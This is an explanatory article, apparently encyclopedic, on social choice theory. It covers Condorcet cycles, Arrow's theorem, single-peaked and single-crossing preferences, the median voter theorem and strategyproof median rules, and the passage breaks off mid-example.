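# Single-peaked, single-crossing and value-restricted preferences: when majority rule gives a consistent ranking

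## Majority cycles and the idea of restricting preferences

Single-peaked, single-crossing and value-restricted preferences are three ways in which voters' preferences can be alike. If any of these conditions holds and the number of voters is odd, majority voting between pairs of options gives a consistent ranking of all the options. If none holds, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even though each voter's own preferences are consistent. These conditions are studied in social choice theory, which examines how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Economists and political scientists developed the field, and computer scientists have joined them more recently.

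### Rankings, profiles and majorities

In social choice theory, *alternatives* are the options a group chooses among, such as candidates, policies or tax rates. A voter's *ranking* lists the alternatives from best to worst. Without ties, m alternatives can be ranked in m! ways, so there are six possible rankings of three alternatives and 24 of four. Every ranking is *transitive*, meaning that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. A *profile* is the list of all voters' rankings in one decision.

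With two alternatives, a group can count which one more voters prefer. The *majority relation* extends this to any number of alternatives by comparing them in pairs. It puts x above y when more voters prefer x to y than y to x. An alternative that beats every other in these comparisons is a *Condorcet winner*, and one that loses to none is a *weak Condorcet winner*. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022), a survey of the field, uses both notions because an even number of voters can tie.

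### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered in 1785 that the majority relation need not be transitive. Three voters are enough to show it:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. A transitive majority ranking would then put A above C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each alternative beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so there is no Condorcet winner.

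Condorcet's own example was larger and less tidy. Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, translates the passage, in which 60 voters hold five of the six possible rankings:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 23 | A, B, C |
| 17 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 8 | C, B, A |

Here A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25.

Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, since each contains more than half. So if A beats B and B beats C, some voter belongs to both majorities and must have the ranking A, B, C. In the same way, "B beats C" and "C beats A" require a voter with the ranking B, C, A, and "C beats A" and "A beats B" require one with C, A, B. The cycle therefore cannot occur unless all three rankings are present, however many voters there are. Having all three does not guarantee a cycle, though. If two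 more voters with the ranking A, B, C are added to the first table, the majority ranking is A, B, C. A cycle in the other direction, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, likewise requires the three reversed rankings.

Three voters with strict rankings of three alternatives can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and by this argument exactly twelve of them produce a cycle. This proportion would be an estimate of how often real groups cycle only if all 216 profiles were equally likely, and there is no general reason to expect that.

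A cycle can also occur below the top of the ranking. Condorcet described an election with five candidates in which A beats everyone, B beats everyone but A, and the remaining three beat one another in a cycle. A group filling one post can still choose A, but a group that needs a complete ranking cannot use majority rule to order the last three. We can therefore ask whether a profile has a Condorcet winner and, more demandingly, whether its whole majority relation is transitive.

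Cycles do not seem to have troubled Condorcet much. He thought of votes as fallible judgements about which candidate would best serve the common good. According to Barnett, Condorcet took a cycle as a sign of uncertainty in the voters' opinions, and put more hope in enlightened voters than in the form of the assembly.

### The order of votes

When the top alternatives cycle, no choice is stable. If the 60 voters settle on A, 35 of them would rather have C. If they move to C, 42 would rather have B. If they move to B, a majority would rather go back to A.

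In practice groups do stop somewhere, because a procedure tells them when to stop, and then the procedure decides. Suppose that the 60 voters first choose between two alternatives and then put the winner against the third, and that everyone votes at each step for the alternative ranked higher:

| First vote | Result | Second vote | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | A, 33–27 | A against C | C, 35–25 |
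| B against C | B, 42–18 | B against A | A, 33–27 |
| C against A | C, 35–25 | C against B | B, 42–18 |

The voters' rankings are the same in every row. Whichever alternative enters last wins, so a chair who knows the rankings and sets the agenda can make any of the three win. The chair loses this power when there is a Condorcet winner, because it beats every alternative it meets and so wins in any order.

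*No Way Out* (2025), a paper on agenda manipulation, lists legislatures, academic committees, international negotiations and boardrooms among the places that use sequences of two-way votes. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow thought he saw a pure cycle in the US Congress of his day among three alternatives: no federal aid to education, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. He gave no vote counts, so the case illustrates a cycle more than it demonstrates one.

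A better-documented example of agenda influence comes from a flying club. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe how their club chose the size and make-up of its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Preliminary discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, opinion was strongly divided, and Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that within some range of circumstances, whose limits they did not know, one can control a group's decision by controlling the agenda alone. This is evidence for the power of agendas more than for cycles, because when people vote between groups of options rather than single options, the order of the votes can matter even if a Condorcet winner exists.

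### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority rule, and some cleverer method would always return a proper ranking. Arrow proved that no method does if it must also meet a few conditions that look modest one by one. In the version now standard, which one finds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), a procedure takes in a profile and returns a comparison of the alternatives for the group. There are five conditions:

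- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure must handle every logically possible profile.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always carry over to the result, whatever the other voters want.
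- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if every voter compares x and y the same way in two profiles, the result compares x and y the same way in both, even if opinions about a third alternative have changed.

By Arrow's theorem, no procedure satisfies all five conditions for a finite group and more than two alternatives. Arrow let voters be indifferent between alternatives, which makes the first condition even broader. With ties allowed, three alternatives have 13 possible rankings, so three voters can form 2,197 profiles.

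Pairwise majority voting respects unanimity, and its ranking of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two. On the unrestricted domain it has no dictator. The only condition it fails is social ordering, because profiles like Condorcet's produce cycles. Keeping majority voting therefore requires giving up either the social ordering condition or the unrestricted domain.

One could ask for less than a full ranking by requiring only the group's strict preferences, not its ties, to be transitive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that, if the other conditions hold, this allows only oligarchies, in which a set of voters get their way whenever they all agree, and each of them can block a strict preference that goes against their own. One could instead give up independence, which would allow methods that award points for positions in the rankings. Arrow did neither in 1950. He still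 rejected comparisons of how much different people gain or lose, kept the other conditions, and concluded that the only one left to drop was the requirement that the procedure work for a wide range of profiles. He wrote that majority voting was unsatisfactory unless one could rule out the "trouble-breeding" patterns of preference in advance.

### Restricting the domain

Arrow required a procedure to cover every profile because one has to choose the procedure before knowing what people want. But sometimes one knows something about their preferences in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a group dividing a pie. If everyone cares only about the size of their own slice, it makes little sense to require a procedure that can handle people who would rather have less. A *domain restriction* is an assumption that limits which profiles can occur. It solves the problem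 of majority cycles if it excludes every profile that produces one.

Plenty of restrictions do no such thing, and the pie is a case in point. Cut it into six equal pieces and let three selfish people vote on three ways of sharing them:

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Person 1 ranks A, B, C; person 2 ranks B, C, A; and person 3 ranks C, A, B. Of the 216 possible profiles, this is the only one consistent with the assumption of selfishness, and it is Condorcet's cycle.

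When there is more than one good to share, assuming that people are self-interested may not narrow down their preferences. Arrow considered someone choosing among three bundles of two goods: five units of the first and one of the second, four and two, or three and three. Each step trades some of the first good for some of the second, so a purely selfish person might rank the bundles in any order. Arrow concluded that people's values had to be sufficiently similar for the difficulty to go away. The restrictions that have proved useful require only a particular, fairly weak kind of similarity, and people can still disagree completely about what is best.

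Three preference restrictions matter most. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the alternatives can be placed in a left-to-right order, called an axis, so that every voter has a favourite and likes alternatives less the further they lie from that favourite on either side. They are *single-crossing* if the voters can be lined up so that, for every pair of alternatives, opinion switches at most once along the line. They are *value-restricted* if every set of three alternatives includes one that no voter ranks best of the three, or one that no voter ranks middle, or one that no voter ranks worst.

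The word "domain" has two meanings in this literature. Most work in social choice uses it for a set of rankings from which each voter may hold any one, regardless of what the others hold. Elkind and colleagues use it for a set of profiles, which is more general because it also covers conditions on how the voters' rankings relate to each other. For example, a domain in this second sense could consist of all profiles of three voters in which at least two have the same ranking. Each voter can still hold any ranking, but majority voting never cycles because the two who agree win every vote.

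Single-peakedness comes in both forms. If the axis is fixed as A–B–C, four of the six rankings fit it, those that do not put B last, and three voters who choose freely among the four can form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. Suppose instead that we require only that some axis suit every voter. With three alternatives, this means that at least one of them is nobody's last choice, and 168 of the 216 profiles qualify. No list of permitted rankings can describe this larger set, because each of the six rankings is single-peaked on some axis. Whether a voter's ranking is allowed depends on the other voters' rankings. In Condorcet's example, voters 1 and 2 fit together on an axis with B in the middle, voters 1 and 3 on one with A in the middle, and voters 2 and 3 on one with C in the middle. No axis suits all three voters, and Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves the proof of this to readers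 as an exercise.

Of the 48 profiles with no common axis, 12 produce a majority cycle. The other 36 still give a transitive majority relation, so single-peakedness, though sufficient for consistency, is not necessary.

The appropriate form depends on what people know before they vote. If the alternatives are sums of money, everyone can see the axis in advance, so it is natural to fix it. An analyst who has ranked ballots but no obvious order of the candidates has to check whether any axis fits them. The difference also affects strategic voting. Elkind and colleagues note that if the axis is fixed, a voter who misreports must still submit a ranking that fits it, whereas if it isn't, a false report could change the axis.

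## A committee choosing one number: the median voter theorem

Five members of a town committee must choose one tax rate. Their favourite rates are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and they decide by majority votes between pairs of rates. The Scottish economist Duncan Black (1948) showed that in such a committee, if preferences are single-peaked along the axis from low rates to high ones, the middle favourite, here 20 per cent, beats every other rate.

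### Preferences over a single quantity

A voter with single-peaked preferences, choosing between two alternatives on the same side of their favourite, prefers the one closer to it. The member who likes 20 best must therefore prefer 15 to 10 and 30 to 40, but may rank 15 and 30 either way because they lie on opposite sides of 20. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, contrasts this with the stronger assumption of Euclidean preferences, under which only distance matters and the same member must prefer 15 to 30.

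There are two other ways to state the condition:

- *No valley*: the voter never ranks an alternative below two others that lie on either side of it.
- *Intervals*: for every number k, the voter's k best alternatives form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

To see that these are equivalent, suppose first that a, b and c lie in that order from left to right, and that a voter ranks b below both a and c. Then b is not the favourite. If the favourite is to the left of b, then b lies between it and c, and a single-peaked voter would prefer b to c. If the favourite is to the right, a single-peaked voter would prefer b to a. So a single-peaked ranking has no valley. Next, suppose the k best alternatives have a gap. Any alternative in the gap ranks below one on each side of it, which makes a valley. So if a ranking has no valley, every top set is an interval. Finally, suppose that every top set is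 an interval, and that x lies between the favourite and y. The smallest top set containing y also contains the favourite, so it contains x. Since y ranks last in that set, x ranks above y, and the ranking is single-peaked.

Elkind and colleagues write that we would be surprised if a politician's favourite income tax rate were 20 per cent, with 70 per cent second and 40 per cent third. This ranking has a valley at 40 per cent, which the politician likes less than both the lower and the higher rate.

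Single-peakedness excludes most rankings. Only an alternative at one end of the axis can be ranked last. With that one removed, only an alternative at one end of what remains can be ranked second to last, and so on until one is left. With m alternatives, there are two choices at each of m−1 steps, which gives 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings. For the committee's five rates, that is 16 of the 120 possible rankings: one with 10 on top, four with 15, six with 20, four with 30 and one with 40. With ten alternatives, it is 512 out of more than 3.6 million.

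Diminishing gains can make a member's preferences over tax rates single-peaked. Suppose a higher rate pays for more public services, and each extra percentage point brings a member less benefit than the last but costs the member at least as much. The net gain from one more point then shrinks as the rate rises. Once it turns negative it stays negative, so the member's satisfaction rises to one peak and then falls. Members can have very different peaks, since some use the services more and some pay more of the tax. The same reasoning applies to a company board setting a price or housemates setting a thermostat. It assumes that voters care only about the number and that gains diminish. The second assumption fails in some models of income tax.

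### Why the middle favourite wins

A rate of 20 per cent beats any lower rate because the members whose favourites are 20, 30 and 40 all prefer it, and they are three of the five voters. It also beats any higher rate, because the members whose favourites are 10, 15 and 20 all prefer it. So 20 per cent is the Condorcet winner.

The general proof uses the same two steps. Number the n voters from left to right by their favourites, with n odd, and let c be the favourite of voter (n+1)/2, the *median voter*. If an alternative lies to the left of c, the median voter and everyone further right prefer c to it. If it lies to the right, the median voter and everyone further left prefer c. Each group has (n+1)/2 members, a majority.

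Only the order of the favourites matters. If the member who wants 40 wanted 90 instead, 20 would still win. One may object that how strongly people feel has no effect on the result, which is true of all majority voting.

Black took the motions as given. If members can propose what they like, 20 has a good chance of reaching a vote, because a majority prefers it to any other rate. But a chair might keep it off the agenda, and the outcome would then depend on how the majority relation orders the other rates.

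### The rest of the majority ranking

With an odd number of voters, the whole majority relation is transitive. A majority cycle among three alternatives requires three rankings in which each alternative comes last once. A single-peaked ranking never puts the middle alternative last, since that would be a valley, so there can be no cycle. An odd number of voters with strict rankings also cannot tie, so if x beats y and y beats z, then x must beat z.

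We can find the ranking by applying the median theorem repeatedly. Suppose that the five members rank the rates as follows:

| Member | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 |
| 2 | 15, 20, 30, 10, 40 |
| 3 | 20, 15, 10, 30, 40 |
| 4 | 30, 20, 40, 15, 10 |
| 5 | 40, 30, 20, 15, 10 |

The median favourite is 20. If we remove it, the rankings of the other four rates are still single-peaked. The members' favourites among these are 10, 15, 15, 30 and 40, whose median is 15, so 15 comes second. If we remove 15 too, the favourites are 10, 30, 10, 30 and 40, whose median is 30. Of the two remaining rates, 10 beats 40 by three votes to two. The majority ranking is therefore 20, 15, 30, 10, 40.

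No member holds that ranking. Member 3, the median voter at the start, ranks 10 above 30, but members 2, 4 and 5 outvote members 1 and 3 on that pair. Elkind and colleagues explain that different voters can be the median voter as alternatives drop out. The median voter's first choice therefore wins, but the rest of the majority ranking can differ from that voter's own. Miller shows that when preferences are Euclidean, the two rankings match because the majority prefers whichever of two alternatives the median voter prefers.

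The majority ranking in the example is itself single-peaked, as it always is when the number of voters is odd. More than half of the voters have their favourites at or to the left of the median. Of any two alternatives to the right of the median, all these voters prefer the one nearer to it, so the majority does too. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to alternatives to the left of the median.

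### Even-numbered committees

If member 5 leaves, the favourites are 10, 15, 20 and 30, and the middle two are 15 and 20. No rate beats either of these or any rate between them, but none of these rates beats all the others. In general, with an even number of voters, the weak Condorcet winners fill the interval between the two middle favourites, and there is an outright winner only if the two coincide. A supermajority rule has a similar effect. If the full committee needed four votes out of five to change the rate, any rate from 15 to 30 would stay in place once adopted.

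Ties can also break transitivity. In an example adapted from Elkind and colleagues, two members of a committee of four rank three rates 20, 10, 30 from best to worst, and the other two rank them 30, 20, 10. Both rankings are single-peaked. The committee ties between 10 and 30 and between 30 and 20, so if a tie meant that two rates were equally good, 10 and 20 would also be equally good. But all four members prefer 20 to 10.

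A chair who can break ties either way could exploit this by putting 20 against 30 and breaking the tie for 30, then putting 30 against 10 and breaking that tie for 10. The committee would end up with a rate of 10, which every member likes less than 20.

Strict majority preferences remain transitive, however, so if x beats y outright and y beats z outright, then x beats z outright. Weymark (2011) reports in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that Black dealt with even numbers of voters by giving one member the power to break ties. If that member always breaks ties according to their own single-peaked ranking, the effect is the same as adding another voter with that ranking. The total is then odd, and the results above apply.

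### Median and average

Instead of holding a series of votes, the committee could ask each member for a favourite rate and take the median, 20, or the average, 23. Taking the average rewards exaggeration, although it seems to make better use of the information. If the others report truthfully, member 4, who wants 30, can raise the average to exactly 30 by reporting 65. Likewise, member 3, who wants 20, can lower it to 20 by reporting 5.

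Neither trick works on the median. If member 4 reports any rate of 20 or more, the median stays at 20. If member 4 reports 12, the median falls to 15, which is worse for someone who wants 30. By misreporting, a member whose favourite is above the median can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and the reverse holds for a member whose favourite is below. Member 3 already gets their favourite rate. So the median rule is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting.

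The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when voters may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof voting rules with three or more possible outcomes are dictatorships. The median rule can be strategyproof without being a dictatorship because it needs to handle only single-peaked preferences.

The median rule is immune to strategic voting because it chooses the Condorcet winner. Suppose that a is the Condorcet winner and some voter would rather have b. A majority that excludes this voter prefers a to b, so nothing the voter reports can make b the Condorcet winner. This argument works for any set of profiles that all have Condorcet winners, single-peaked or not. In 2002, the economists Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly proved that, on the set of all such profiles with an odd number of voters, choosing the Condorcet winner is the only strategyproof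 rule that is not a dictatorship and allows every alternative to win. Single-peaked profiles on a fixed axis are a smaller set, on which other rules also meet these conditions.

### Moulin's phantom votes

A rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike, and efficient if it never picks an alternative when there is another that everyone prefers. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that when preferences are single-peaked on a fixed axis, the strategyproof rules with both properties are exactly those that add n−1 fixed votes to the n voters' favourites and take the median of all 2n−1 numbers. The fixed votes, often called *phantoms*, may sit anywhere on the axis but must be placed before anyone votes.

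For the committee of five, this means four phantoms and a median that is the fifth of nine numbers. Suppose that the law allows rates from 0 to 50 per cent:

| Phantoms | All nine votes in order | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 10, 15, **20**, 30, 40, 50, 50 | 20 |
| 0, 0, 0, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 10, **15**, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 15 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 10, 15, 20, 25, **25**, 25, 25, 30, 40 | 25 |
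| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 10, 15, 20, **20**, 30, 30, 40, 40 | 20 |

In the first row, the phantoms cancel and leave the ordinary median. The second row amounts to a supermajority requirement, since the outcome is the highest rate that at least four members would accept as a minimum. In the third row, 25 per cent is the default, and the committee departs from it only if all five favourites lie on the same side.

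The evenly spaced phantoms in the last row give a strategyproof approximation to the average. Their outcome equals the ordinary median here. But if three members wanted 0 and two wanted 50, the ordinary median would be 0, while the average and the outcome with evenly spaced phantoms would both be 20.

All these rules are strategyproof for the same reason as the median: by misreporting, a voter can only push the outcome away from his or her own favourite. The harder part of the theorem is showing that there are no others. Moulin assumed that voters report only their favourites. Weymark shows that this assumption is unnecessary, because any efficient strategyproof rule on this domain depends only on the favourites. If we drop efficiency but still assume that only favourites count, there are n+1 phantoms instead of n−1. The phantoms can then outnumber the voters, so if all six phantoms are at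 25, the outcome for the committee of five is 25 whatever its members report.

Moulin concluded that it makes little sense to object to the median or its variants when the alternatives lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked. This seems right as far as misreporting goes, but the theorem doesn't specify where to put the phantoms, and the table shows how much can depend on their placement.

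### Members with no preference

The theorem assumes that every voter has a favourite option. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, allow some voters not to care which level of a public good the group picks. Such a voter gains nothing by lying about their preferences, but also loses nothing by lying to help someone else.

Suppose member 5 stops caring about the tax rate. The remaining favourites are 10, 15, 20 and 30, and the committee's rule is to take the lower of the two middle ones, 15. If member 5 now pretends to want 40, there are five votes again and the outcome rises to 20. Member 4 gains and member 5 loses nothing. If the rule is to take the higher middle favourite instead, member 5 can help member 1 by pretending to want 10. Under either rule, no single member can gain by lying, but two members can cooperate so that one gains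 without making the other worse off.

This problem does not arise with single-peaked preferences alone, because a rule that is strategyproof for individuals is also strategyproof for groups. De and colleagues ask which rules neither individuals nor pairs can manipulate when voters may be indifferent. They also require that every level be the outcome of some profile. With three or more voters, only what they call *target rules with a default* qualify. Such a rule fixes a target level in advance. If the target lies between the voters' lowest and highest favourites, it is the outcome. Otherwise, the outcome is the favourite nearest to the target. A separate default applies if no voter has a favourite.

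When everyone has a favourite, a target rule is Moulin's rule with all the phantoms in one place, as in the third row of the table. The outcome depends little on how many members want each level. With a target of 25, four members who want 10 and one who wants 40 get 25. That is a serious drawback, which a committee has to accept to stop favours between pairs, but not if it worries only about individual lies. However, individual strategyproofness does not guarantee a sensible rule when voters can be indifferent. De and colleagues construct a strategyproof rule that can choose an extreme level even though the only voter who cares would prefer the middle. Efficiency therefore has to be a separate requirement, whereas in the ordinary single-peaked case it follows from strategyproofness if every level can win.

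### Black, Arrow and Downs

Arrow arrived at single-peakedness independently of Black and included it in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Black had described preference curves with a single peak, while Arrow's definition was essentially the no-valley condition. The two men argued bitterly over who had the idea first, a dispute that Igersheim (2025) reconstructs in *Duncan Black and group decision-making* from archives in Glasgow, Stanford and Chicago. Arrow's book overshadowed Black's work, and Black owed much of his later recognition to American researchers, including Ronald Coase, Gordon Tullock and William Riker, who promoted his work from the 1960s. Black eventually became known as the founding father of public choice, the study of politics using the methods of economics.

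People often use the name "median voter theorem" for a different claim, which the economist Anthony Downs made in 1957: two parties competing for a majority will both move towards the median voter's position. Miller traces this idea to remarks by Harold Hotelling in 1929. Black's theorem concerns a committee whose members vote directly on motions, without parties. It explains why the median is attractive to a party, since a party there would beat a rival anywhere else if everyone voted for the party whose policy they preferred. Concluding that parties will move there also requires assuming that there are only two of them, that they care more about winning than about policy, that they know where the median is, and that voters believe them when they move.

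Any of these can fail while Black's theorem still holds. For example, when an American state sends one Democrat and one Republican to the Senate, the two usually vote quite differently even though they represent the same electorate. This counts somewhat against Downs's prediction, but it is not evidence that the state's voters lack single-peaked preferences.

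## Voting on an income tax: single-crossing preferences

Three people with incomes of 10, 36 and 74 vote on a flat income tax of 0, 25 or 50 per cent. The government shares the revenue equally among them, but any positive tax costs 1.5 per head to run. The average income is 40, so a 25 per cent tax raises 10 per head and a 50 per cent tax raises 20. The voters end up with these amounts:

| Income | No tax | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | Ranking |
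| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 + 10 − 1.5 = 16 | 5 + 20 − 1.5 = 23.5 | 50, 25, 0 |
| 36 | 36 | 27 + 10 − 1.5 = 35.5 | 18 + 20 − 1.5 = 36.5 | 50, 0, 25 |
| 74 | 74 | 55.5 + 10 − 1.5 = 64 | 37 + 20 − 1.5 = 55.5 | 0, 25, 50 |

The middle earner has slightly less than the average income, so redistribution brings them only 1 at the lower tax rate and 2 at the higher. The running cost is 1.5 at either rate, so they lose 0.5 overall at the lower rate and gain 0.5 at the higher.

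Each of the three rates is some voter's last choice. Only the two ends of an axis can come last in a single-peaked ranking, so no axis makes all three voters' rankings single-peaked. Yet the majority relation is transitive: 50 beats 0, 50 beats 25 and 0 beats 25, each by two votes to one. The majority ranking is therefore 50, 0, 25, the same as the middle earner's.

### The representative voter

Majority rule gives a consistent ranking here because the voters can be ordered by income, even though no ordering of the tax rates makes their preferences single-peaked. From the poorest voter to the richest, the preference between each pair of rates switches once. Only the poorest voter prefers 25 to 0, while the poorest and middle voters both prefer 50 to 0 and 50 to 25.

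The profile is therefore single-crossing, meaning that for each pair of alternatives, the voters who prefer one stand on one side of those who prefer the other. The economist Paul Rothstein called this condition *order restriction*. His version allows ties, with indifferent voters standing between the two groups. Some economists also put the alternatives in order and require every switch in preference along the line of voters to go the same way, for example towards lower taxes as income rises. When rankings are strict, every single-crossing profile meets this requirement if we order the alternatives as the first voter in the line ranks them, because every switch then goes from an earlier alternative to a later one.

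Rothstein (1991), in *Representative Voter Theorems*, defines a representative voter as one whose strict preferences the majority always shares, if the number of voters is odd. In a single-crossing profile, the voter in the middle of the line is representative. To prove this, let the number of voters n be odd, and suppose the middle voter prefers x to y. Everyone who prefers y to x must be on the same side of the middle voter, since otherwise opinion would switch twice. So the middle voter and everyone on the other side prefer x to y. That is at least (n+1)/2 voters, a majority. The same holds for every pair, so the majority ranking is the middle voter's ranking, which is transitive.

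Single-peaked preferences do not guarantee a representative voter. In the town committee, for example, nobody held the majority ranking.

With an even number of voters there are two middle voters, and x beats y outright only if both prefer x. Each middle voter's favourite is a weak Condorcet winner. Elkind and colleagues show that if all the voters have different rankings, only one ordering of the voters is single-crossing, apart from its reverse, so an analyst has little freedom to choose who is in the middle.

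### Why income puts voters in order

In the tax example, raising the rate from t to t′ changes the final income of someone who earns y by

(t′ − t) × (40 − y),

less 1.5 if t is zero. For any two rates, this gain falls steadily as y rises, so it can change from positive to negative only once. Setting it to zero gives the income at which people switch: 34 for the choice between 0 and 25, 37 for 0 and 50, and 40 for 25 and 50. These three cut-offs divide everyone, apart from people exactly on a boundary, into four groups:

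| Income | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Below 34 | 50, 25, 0 |
| 34 to 37 | 50, 0, 25 |
| 37 to 40 | 0, 50, 25 |
| Above 40 | 0, 25, 50 |

A million people could vote instead of three, and as long as the average income stayed at 40 the profile would still be single-crossing.

The same argument works whenever the difference between a voter's payoffs from two policies rises, or falls, steadily with some trait of the voter. Besides income, Elkind and colleagues mention productivity, years of education and how much people discount the future. The condition doesn't restrict how one voter's payoff changes from policy to policy, which determines whether preferences are single-peaked. The running cost makes the middle earner's payoff dip at 25 per cent, but everyone bears the same cost, so it doesn't affect how the difference in payoffs varies with income.

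Taxes also affect how much people work, which is another reason preferences over tax rates may not be single-peaked. A moderate tax may hurt someone who still works full time, while a higher one leads them to cut their hours. Once they earn little, a further increase costs them little, and they may gain if it still raises the grant.

But the voters can still be ordered by their earnings. Suppose we measure well-being in money. A small increase in the tax rate costs each person that fraction of their current earnings and changes everyone's grant by the same amount. Small adjustments in hours make almost no difference, because people have already chosen the hours that suit them best. If one person earns more than another at every tax rate, each small increase is worse for the higher earner than for the lower earner. The same is true of any large increase, since it is made up of small ones.

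Kevin Roberts used this condition, that the order of earnings is the same under every tax, in a 1977 paper on voting over taxes. James Mirrlees's 1971 theory of optimal taxation had made the related assumption that a more able person needs less extra consumption to be willing to earn another pound. Under this assumption, if we draw a curve through combinations of earnings and consumption that one person likes equally, it can cross another person's curve only once. By the 1990s, economists had several conditions of this kind. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that each implies or is equivalent to a single-crossing condition on voters' rankings.

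### Predicting the size of government

If the voter with the median income is decisive, one can predict the tax rate from that voter's position. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, did this for redistribution, leaving aside public goods such as roads and defence. Voters in their model understand that the government must take from some people what it gives to others, and that taxes discourage work. The decisive voter favours raising the rate until the extra grant from another small increase no longer covers the extra tax they pay. The lower this voter's income relative to the average, the higher the rate they choose.

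Extending the vote to poorer people should therefore make government larger, because it lowers the decisive voter's income. So should a rise in inequality that raises the average income relative to the median.

The evidence is mixed. *On the Size of U.S. Government* applies a version of the model in which people save and vote repeatedly, with incomes and wealth matched to postwar American data, and predicts total transfers close to the actual level. But a study of American states from 1979 to 1991 found little sign that redistribution grew with income inequality. That result does not show whether preferences are single-crossing, because the prediction also depends on the poor voting as often as the rich and on elections being decided by redistribution.

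The model also depends on restricting the vote to flat taxes. If people could propose any division of their total income, majorities could cycle as they did over the pie. Allowing tax rates to vary with income brings back some of this cycling problem. *Politics and Income Taxes* surveys work on voting over such taxes and gives new results on when one of them can beat each of the others in a majority vote.

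### Single-crossing and single-peaked preferences compared

The tax example is single-crossing but not single-peaked. For the reverse, suppose four members of the town committee rank the rates 10, 15, 20 and 30 as follows:

| Member | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20, 15, 10, 30 |
| 2 | 20, 15, 30, 10 |
| 3 | 15, 20, 10, 30 |
| 4 | 15, 20, 30, 10 |

All four rankings are single-peaked on the axis from low to high, but no ordering of the members makes them single-crossing, because the members differ in two unrelated ways. In a single-crossing order, members 1 and 2, who prefer 20 to 15, would have to occupy the two places at one end of the line. Members 1 and 3, who prefer 10 to 30, would also have to occupy the two places at one end. In a line of four, two such pairs are either the same or have no member in common, but these two share only member 1.

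Neither condition therefore implies the other. *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) gives a single-crossing example with three voters that fails even antichain single-peakedness, a weaker condition than single-peakedness.

Single-crossing implies single-peakedness if every alternative is some voter's favourite. Take the first voter's ranking as the axis. If preferences were not single-peaked on it, some voter j would rank an alternative b below both a and c, where a, b and c lie in that order on the axis. Let i be a voter whose favourite is b. The first voter and i both prefer b to c, while j prefers c to b, so i must stand between the first voter and j. But the first voter and j both prefer a to b, while i prefers b to a. Preferences between a and b would then switch twice, which single-crossing rules out. The argument does not apply to the tax example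 because 25 per cent is nobody's favourite. Elkind and colleagues report that a profile has both properties exactly when it can be obtained by removing zero or more voters from a single-crossing profile in which every alternative is some voter's favourite.

Single-crossing limits how many different rankings a profile can contain. Each time the ranking changes along the line, at least one pair of alternatives switches order, and that pair cannot switch again. Since m alternatives form m(m−1)/2 pairs, there can be at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 rankings. For three alternatives the limit is four, which the income groups above reach. For five it is 11, compared with 16 single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis, and for ten it is 46, compared with 512. The limit can be reached for any m by starting with one ranking and moving its top alternative down one place at a time until it is last, then moving the new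 top alternative down until it is second to last, and so on until the ranking is reversed.

This also affects which rules are strategyproof. Suppose each voter may report any ranking in a single-crossing set to which no other ranking can be added. Alejandro Saporiti proved in 2009 that the strategyproof rules that treat voters alike and respect a unanimous favourite are again Moulin's medians with phantom votes, but each phantom vote must be for an alternative that is ranked first in at least one of the set's rankings. In the four rankings of the tax example, only 0 and 50 per cent are ranked first, so no such rule can choose 25 per cent.

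Euclidean preferences have both properties when all the positions lie on one line. For any two alternatives, voters on one side of the midpoint prefer one and voters on the other side prefer the other. The converse fails, as these three rankings show:

| Voter | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | b, c, d, e, a, f |
| 2 | d, c, b, e, a, f |
| 3 | d, e, c, f, b, a |

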